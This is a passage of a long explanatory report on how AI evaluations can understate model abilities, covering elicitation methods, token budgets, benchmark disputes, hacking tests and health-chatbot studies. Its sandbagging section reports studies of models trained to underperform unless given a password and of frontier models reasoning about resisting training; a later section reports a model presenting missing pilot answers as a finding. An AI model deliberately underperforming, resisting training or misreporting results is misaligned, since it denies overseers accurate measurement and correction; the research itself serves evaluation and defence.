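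*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of locked model to compare elicitation methods, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and training it on demonstrations. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), methods based on further training were generally the most effective. This supports the safety-case requirement that testers train a model on the dangerous task before concluding that it can't do it.

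Locked abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. The lock is a simple rule about whether a password is present, whereas an ordinary model's performance can depend on its prompt in much more complicated ways. The researchers had also just trained the model to do the task well, which may make the skill unusually easy to recover. They tested part of this concern with very small models on the toy task. Models that had learned the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned it afterwards, but still needed only a small number.

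Some natural failures, such as those caused by a faulty scaffold, are easier to fix than any lock is to remove. The high recovery rates therefore can't simply be used as detection rates for a triage study or a weapons test. But they do show that a model can fail on every ordinary prompt and still succeed after training on a single example.

### What tools, prompts and extra training added

Nobody knows the full extent of an ordinary model's abilities, so researchers can only measure how much one set-up improves on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gathered results on many such improvements and expressed each one as the extra computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new technique.

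For example, other researchers had taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computing power to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that the tools helped as much as increasing the computing power used in training more than 20-fold. Asking models to reason step by step helped as much as a more than 9-fold increase on many tests and required no training. Most of the techniques helped as much as a more than 5-fold increase, and the extra training they needed typically used less than 1% as much computing power as the original training.

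These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on tests of following instructions, but none on many other language tests.

These results are also dated, because testers today start with models that already use tools and reason at length before they answer. A critic therefore can't assume that a current test has missed a 20-fold improvement. But outsiders can still find cheap improvements after a developer has finished testing, so Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

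### What larger running budgets added

The most careful recent measurements concern how many tokens a model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than published tests usually allow. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when it grew too long and let them submit new answers up to 999 times. Each model made ten separate attempts at every task, and in half of them it was told after each submission whether the answer was right.

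| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks by typed command) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software projects) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
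| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only twelve problems and has a margin of error of plus or minus 11 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not.

Tokens still matter on the two software tests, despite the small gains in the table. Published tests of software skills already allow large budgets, and the table measures only the gain from exceeding them. AISI reports that raising the budget on these tests from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Critics who say that a software test gave the model too few tokens therefore need to check how many the testers allowed.

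Hacking tests show the largest effects. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. A safety report based on the smaller budget would have understated what the same models could do.

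AISI attributes this to task length. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to be the ones that matter in a safety test. The evidence for this pattern comes only from hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around it.

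A larger token budget also helps newer models more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but did not consistently use fewer tokens. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

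### Who picks the best answer

Testers can miss some of what models can do on HealthBench, even though extra tokens added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the middle of the range they observed. The success rate was about 14 points higher when they counted the best answer a model gave in a run, including second and third tries, instead of its first. Splitting the budget across ten separate runs, instead of one long one, raised the rate from 50% to 78%.

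A run of ten answers counts as a success here if any of them was good, which assumes that someone can tell which one it was. When the researchers scored only the first answer or only the last, success rates fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, another model acting as judge picked out enough good answers to recover much of the loss on some tests.

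Extra attempts are much more useful to someone who can tell which one succeeded. An attacker who asks for ten versions of a program can run them all and keep the one that works, so a safety test should give full credit for the best of ten. A worried person who gets ten different opinions about chest pain can't check them this way. The objection that a model would have succeeded on another try is therefore much stronger against a hacking test than against a triage study, unless the health tool itself can choose among its answers.

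### How to run an elicitation experiment

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) summarises the rules that the UK institute's own researchers follow. They choose a baseline, the plain set-up that any improvement must beat, and decide in advance what kind of analysis to do. They run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report what failed as well as what worked, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

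International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) turns part of this into numbers. The network joins public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and its guidance is for outside evaluators running automatically graded tests. It tells them to divide the test questions into three sets:

- a handful, perhaps two to five, to look at by hand and get a feel for how the model behaves;
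- 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final result, which they should not look at until the tuning is over.

The network calls breaking this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. For example, suppose a model passes 30% of tasks whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks. If chance affects each prompt separately, the luckiest prompt will score about 42%. The tester could report in good faith that better prompting added 12 points, even though it added nothing. On new tasks, the same prompt would score about 30%.

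The rule against tuning prompts on the final questions protects both sides of the argument, because breaking it will lead a developer to exaggerate how useful a product is and a critic to exaggerate how much a safety test missed.

Holding questions back makes the final score less precise, though. A test of 100 questions might leave only 25 for the final result, and a score of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 20 points. The network therefore treats its percentages as a starting point. Each set needs enough questions, so a tester with thousands can use a much smaller share for tuning.

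Comparisons also need equal budgets. If a new scaffold gets ten attempts and the old one gets one, nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the extra attempts made the difference. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets, and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget instead of a single score. The network asks testers to keep the scoring identical for every model but lets them vary the prompts when they want to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

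Readers need a record of the search as well as its result. The network asks testers to note which settings they tried, which they dropped and why they chose the final one. Someone who alleges underelicitation can then point to a method missing from the record. Without the record, the objection is hard to confirm or refute.

None of these rules defines when a tester has done enough. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and matches its effort to the attacker it is considering, because attackers differ in expertise, prompting skill and access to computing power. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

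### When the score stops rising

A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit than one that is still climbing, but it only shows the limit of the method in use. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked two simulated networks. Their scores rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied, and did not level off. McFadyen and colleagues later ran five models to 100 million tokens on one of those networks, and two did level off. The two plateaus meant different things, because the oldest model stayed near the bottom while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

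The reason a run ended often shows whether a larger token budget would have helped. When models got no feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model had started repeating the same answer, and very few because it had run out of tokens. A larger budget would have changed little in those runs. A different scaffold, a new tool or a hint about where to look might have changed more. McFadyen and colleagues tried only one scaffold, and they present their results as a lower bound.

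Before researchers described step-by-step reasoning in 2022, testers could have missed it altogether. A tester could have tried every prompt in use, seen the scores level off and concluded that a model was bad at multi-step arithmetic, when a short instruction to reason step by step would have improved its scores considerably.

A levelled-off score is still some evidence of a model's limits. If prompts, tools, larger budgets and further training have all stopped helping, an untried method can raise the score only by working in a way that none of them does. Finding such a method is less likely than finding a better prompt when testers have spent only an afternoon looking, but nobody can yet calculate how much less likely.

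### When the model holds back

A score can also level off because of strategic underperformance, which more attempts, larger budgets and better prompts may not overcome.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can distinguish models that deliberately underperform from honest ones. For the main contest, one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless they saw a password, and three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which were which. In 160 hours of work, they read the models' answers, tried prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and accused all three honest models.

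They then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been holding back.

Someone who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to settle that question. If training raises a model's score on a weapons test, the developer has to plan for the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. This holds even if the training taught the model something new, as long as attackers could train it the same way. Patients cannot retrain a health tool, so its score after training is little evidence of the advice they would get today.

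Training on other tasks did not restore the hidden performance, and neither did training the models not to refuse. This fits the earlier finding that demonstrations do little to restore it when they come from an area where the model performs normally. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on correct answers to the dangerous-capability test itself before trusting a low score.

It is unclear how far to rely on this result. Two recoveries out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%, and both models were derived from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had also directly trained the models to hold back. A model with its own reason to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist the training used to recover its performance.

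Training by trial and error seems less dependable than training on example solutions for recovering hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues usually recovered locked abilities through trial and error, but Jang and colleagues built models that kept underperforming on biology and AI research tasks throughout such training. Training on example solutions quickly recovered these models' abilities, and monitoring could detect the models. Jang and colleagues also examined ordinary frontier models, which sometimes reasoned about resisting training when they knew enough about their situation, but mostly lacked the tendency to act on that reasoning.

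The most reliable remedy therefore depends on having correct answers to show the model. Doctors can write them for triage, but the few people who could write them for a dangerous skill may be hard to recruit, and the model's hidden ability may exceed theirs.

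## Benchmark and agent failures

Researchers who lock an ability into a model know what their test should find, but nobody knows this when an ordinary model does badly on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers then need further work to determine whether the low score came from the model or the test.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, a group at Apple published a paper that the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal both covered, and that critics of AI took as proof that language models cannot reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time:

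- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **River Crossing:** get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Checker Jumping:** make a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones change places by sliding and jumping.
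- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. It had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds solved almost nothing. Near that size the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although most of them had plenty left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely changed their results. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

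Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had caused the collapse. This was right about River Crossing. Apple had set puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every one as a failure, but a boat that holds three people cannot get more than five pairs across under these rules, so no elicitation could have produced a success. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles in a revised version of their paper but kept their conclusion, because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

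Lawsen's case about Tower of Hanoi was weaker, because most models collapsed before they reached nine disks, when the solution still fit well within the token allowance. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and writing down one move takes about 10 tokens. Eight disks therefore need about 2,600 tokens. The solution still fits at twelve disks, which need about 41,000 tokens, but not at thirteen, which need about 82,000.

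The first version of Lawsen's reply put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. Lawsen had assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again at every step of its thinking. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the figure. In the corrected reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests instead that models choose to stop early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

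Apple's records of where the solutions went wrong count against this explanation. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves.

One mistake ruins a whole Tower of Hanoi solution, so a low error rate per move can look like a collapse on longer puzzles. A model that makes one random mistake every 40 moves would solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about once in 600 attempts. But it would also solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so its mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

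Other critics blamed the randomness in how a model picks each token. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed it for DeepSeek-R1, and the model still collapsed on every puzzle. This is good evidence that randomness does not cause the collapse, as they argue. But in Blocks World, the model collapsed at 4 blocks without the randomness and only at 30 with it, so a single setting can move the collapse point a long way.

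Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Listing every move would have taken about 330,000 tokens. The models had evidently learned the method, but Apple had never doubted that, since standard solutions were probably in their training data. Apple barred tools for the same reason a teacher bars software from an exam on integration by hand. Someone who just wants the puzzle solved can run the program, so Apple's result is weak evidence of what a user could get from these models.

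Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of the output-length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to have trouble at four disks. In most of those trials the copies broke no rules but went back and forth without finishing.

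On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with a boat that holds two, the size Apple used for its three-pair puzzle. Apple did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this success shows that the River Crossing failure does not apply to reasoning models in general, but leaves open whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have done better.

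Only a narrow part of Apple's finding survives. Several reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably write out a Tower of Hanoi solution beyond about eight disks, even when the work was split into short pieces or the prompt included the method. This is a real weakness in carrying out long procedures without tools, but it does not establish whether such models can reason in general. Shojaee and colleagues describe their puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

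### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard requires an agent to reproduce the results of published research by getting the original code to run and interpreting its output. Its maintainers tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. The following week, Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After three days of checking, they announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that they no longer considered the benchmark a challenge for current agents. The official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now carries a note that the new scaffold "drastically outperforms" the old one.

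This is about as clean a demonstration of underelicitation as a benchmark can provide, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that Opus 4.5 could not reproduce research would already have been wrong at the time. Claude Code is a general programming tool, so its advantage probably didn't come from being tailored to these papers.

The new scaffold didn't make every model good at the task. According to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the scaffold, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62%, Sonnet 4 scored 47% and Opus 4.1 scored 42%.

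Part of the low score came from faulty grading rather than poor elicitation. Aigazine reports that Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95% when people checked its work by hand. If so, about three-quarters of the failures that the automatic grader had recorded in the new scaffold were really successes. A faulty grader lowers a test's detection rate just as a bad prompt does, but testers have to read the failed answers to find the fault, because better prompts won't reveal it.

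Aigazine also compares the regraded 95% with the older models' automatic scores, which exaggerates Opus 4.5's lead. Unless someone regrades the older models too, the fair comparison is between the automatic scores, 78% and 62%.

Benchmark makers often have a good reason to use the same scaffold for every model. Bespoke Labs, for instance, does this in its AutoResearch test because scaffolds affect performance and the company wants to compare models. A shared scaffold is suitable for ranking models, but it is a mistake to treat a model's score as the most it can do.

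### Epoch's own work

Hand grading removes one source of false failures but takes much more labour. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported testing models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judging the results by the standards they apply to human employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that six models attempted 11 tasks and summarised the verdict as "not yet". The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

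The conclusion was the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

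The October tasks required models to use tools and gather context themselves, and for the graphics task the models had many examples of Epoch's style. The usual complaint that testers typed one bare question into a chat window therefore does not fit this study well. Even with those examples, Fable 5.1 put far too much into its chart.

Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas in research tasks. A more specific objection, that a scaffold demanding several drafts might correct the reliance on first attempts, has some force. But the models also preferred their own output to better human work, so they might not recognise which draft was best. If an Epoch researcher had to choose the draft, the task would no longer be fully automated.

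The study tested whether Epoch could hand a task over, so a success that needed a skilled employee's help each time would not overturn the result. But if Fable 5.2 met the standard in a scaffold that Epoch could build once and reuse, the November result would have understated what Epoch could automate. The objection is therefore a reasonable argument for rerunning the study, but so far it gives little reason to reject the result.

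Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The headline "no model passed any task" therefore applies only to the tasks left after Epoch removed one that a model could already do.

One of the October failures was a case of underelicitation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues counted this as a flaw in the setup, as a reviewer should if a human researcher's paper did the same.

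### The hardest simulated network

The same question arises for safety tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated company networks, which a model has to break into without human help. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported results from the hardest of these. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

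Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated fault cut off a twelfth. The median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

Some of the test conditions made the task easier than a real attack, and others made it harder.

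| Condition | How it affects what the result shows |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Right for measuring ability, but the public versions would refuse or limit much of this work |
| A set-up error gave the models access to internal systems | They started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without login details, so the runs say little about breaking in from outside |
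| The network had automated defences but no security team | The runs do not show whether the models could avoid detection |
| The models had no internet access | Harder than for most real attackers |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| AISI had not planted a route for the models to find | Harder than its earlier networks, and closer to a real target |

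According to Thesis9, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on the abilities of the models that succeeded.

### A better model or a better test

GPT-6 Astra succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, but this does not show that AISI had underelicited GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-6 Astra may be better at hacking. In the CORE-Bench case, the same model succeeded when testers tried again.

Other tests suggest that it is. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, ran both on its own tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, were as follows:

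| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are rough at best. But GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level where either model solved anything. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

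Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model finding and exploiting serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. But the model had clear limitations against hardened targets and did worse on tasks that required it to stay coherent for a long time, and AISI's network presented both difficulties.

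A modest difference between two models can produce completely different results on a long task where one mistake can end the attempt. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in about 0.5% of runs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in about 60%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so these figures only illustrate how sharply results can change.

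None of this rules out underelicitation. GPT-6 Astra could be much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol could still have succeeded with more help. As Thesis9 notes, AISI itself says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even a dozen failed runs in a row would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22% in the same set-up.

GPT-6 Astra serves as a positive control for part of the procedure. Its success shows that the network was possible to beat, unlike Apple's six-pair puzzles, and that the tools worked well enough for at least one model. It does not show that the procedure suited GPT-5.6 Sol, which might need a larger budget or more explicit instructions.

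Someone has to rerun the old model to find out whether the original test understated its abilities. A useful rerun would keep GPT-5.6 Sol and the network the same and change the prompts, the scaffold and the running budget. A success would show that people could already do more with the model, on sale since July, than the first test suggested. If the model kept failing under varied conditions, the original result would be much stronger evidence of a limit.

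A comparison that changes both the model and the set-up cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in scores. MindStudio describes an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with an adapter, which appears to have kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and showed it beside older models' scores from less favourable conditions. Testing with the adapter may be fair, especially if real products preserve reasoning in the same way, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new model.

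| What changed | Example | What the later success shows about the earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The set-up only | Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | The earlier test missed something the model could do |
| The model only | GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network | The task was possible, but the older model may still have been unable to do it |
| Both | GPT-6 Astra with the adapter on ARC-AGI-3 | Nothing definite until someone runs an older model with the adapter |

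Even a comparison between models can be unreliable when each has only a few runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that on an earlier AISI network, which did have a planted route, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 runs out of 10 and the previous version in 3. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time if each had roughly a 50% chance of succeeding on any run. The newer version also beat a second network that no model had beaten before, which is somewhat better evidence that it had improved.

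If GPT-5.6 Sol was less able, AISI's method worked, and its next null result deserves some trust. If the method missed an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol had, it may also miss abilities in later models. The same distinction applies to failure studies. If a current model solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, Apple's result would be out of date, as old failures cited in papers often are, but this would not show that Apple had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet unfairly.

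### Scores that are too high

A higher score on a rerun does not show underelicitation if the extra successes come from leaked answers or from a scaffold that does the work for the model.

Leaked answers are hard to detect from a single score, which is partly why Shojaee and colleagues at Apple chose to test models on puzzles. They also ran models on an American mathematics competition. The models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, whereas human contestants had done better in 2025. The 2025 problems were therefore probably no harder, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data.

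The same pattern is ambiguous without a human comparison. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered the older flaws, or the newer ones may have been harder. To find out, testers could give both sets to human experts, or to a model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model also scored much lower on the newer set, memory would be a poor explanation for the gap.

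How much a leak of test answers matters depends on the claim. Remembered answers are not evidence that a model can find flaws in software it has never seen. But a remembered attack works as well as a new one against an old, unpatched system, so a safety test that excluded every remembered success could underestimate the danger.

A scaffold can contain answers too. If a tester watches an agent fail to install an old program and adds a rule telling it which version to use, the score on that task will go up, but the rule won't help with the next research paper. Tasks held back until the tuning is over will expose this overfitting. Bespoke Labs takes a similar precaution with agents. The agents can submit work as often as they like during a 24-hour run and see a score after each submission, but they never see their score on the hidden test.

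Benchmarks have enough faults that both high and low scores need checking. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks for its October bulletin, verified one and judged three to be flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

### Hints that reveal and hints that supply

Better elicitation often means telling the model more, so testers need to know when they have told it too much. Greenblatt and colleagues excluded prompts that supply the ability being tested, such as a prompt containing a dictionary in a translation test. But many hints partly reveal an ability and partly supply it.

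Zencoder notes that the standard instructions for SWE-Bench Pro, a test on real software projects, specify interface names, class structures and naming conventions for variables. If the automatic tests look for a function by name, a model has to be told the name, or correct code would fail. Describing the class structure gives away more, because deciding how to organise the code is part of a programmer's job. A score with these instructions is therefore better evidence that a model can carry out a fairly detailed specification than that it can start from a customer's vague complaint.

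Testers can check whether a hint supplies the ability being tested by giving it to a model known to lack that ability. If that model then succeeds, the hint probably supplied what was missing. They can also try the same hint on new tasks with different answers. "Ask about anything that would change how urgent this is" could help with many patients, whereas "consider a heart attack" helps only with some. Testers can also use a deliberately misleading hint. If a chatbot sends a person with a pulled muscle to hospital because the prompt mentioned heart attacks, its correct answers with that prompt are weak evidence of good judgement.

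The origin of a hint sometimes shows whether it draws out a model's ability or gives away the answer. A security expert who doesn't know how to break into the network can still tell a model to keep a list of what it has tried, but would need to know much of the answer to say with confidence which machine to attack first. In a rerun of GPT-5.6 Sol, testers would have to withhold the routes that the Astra models found. Otherwise, a success would show only that GPT-5.6 Sol can follow a route that another model discovered.

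Extra help makes a model's success less convincing, but it can make a failure more convincing. The models in Apple's study kept failing at Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt gave them the method, so they can't have failed because they didn't know it. The set-up error on AISI's network gave the Astra models unintended access, which leaves open whether they could have got in from outside. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, it failed at an easier task than the one AISI had planned. Thesis9 reports that AISI will run the next version of the network from two starting points, one outside it and one with an existing foothold, which should show how much the extra access helps.

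## Clinical studies of health chatbots

A health chatbot helps only if its user describes the problem well enough and then acts on the right part of the answer. The tests of puzzle-solving and hacking involved no human user. In February 2026, Nature Medicine published two studies of chatbots' health advice. In one, members of the public used the chatbots, and the other used cases written by doctors. Critics of both studies said the researchers had not tested the models as people use them today.

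### What people got out of the models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home, choose what to do next, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

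The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
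|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using a model | About as often as people using a model |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and they were worse at recognising what might be wrong. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group.

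Poor communication explains much of users' failure to name conditions but less of their failure to choose the right next step. Models working alone chose the right step 56.3% of the time, so people who always followed their advice would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Llama 3 alone was right 48.8% of the time, which was not reliably better than the people using it.

The transcripts show that users often left out information the models needed. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of answers when the model had the whole scenario. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible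 headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People then failed to use much of the models' advice. The models' responses included a relevant condition about twice as often as users' final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

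The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their success in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did in it. A weapons test in which a model plays the novice could likewise fail to predict how real novices would do. Researchers have also run trials with real novices in the laboratory.

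### Old models and unskilled users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. According to the American broadcaster NPR, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT, and the company argues that it has since fixed some of the problems.

The study recruited participants to match the UK's adult population because it aimed to measure ordinary use, so complaints that they were bad at prompting miss the point. Andrew Bean told NPR that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model", whereas doctors are trained to ask about symptoms that a patient might not think to mention.

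A better objection is that the participants were acting. They were not in pain, they earned £2.25, and they couldn't answer the model's questions about details missing from the scenario. But the control group was acting too, so acting can explain why that group did better only if it harms a conversation more than a web search.

The complaint that studies use old models is easier to check, at least in tests without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases that real people had described online. Each model sorted every case ten times into emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. Newer models were not more accurate overall. The most accurate was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, at 74%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right about 52% of the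 time, and all but one of its 217 errors were too cautious.

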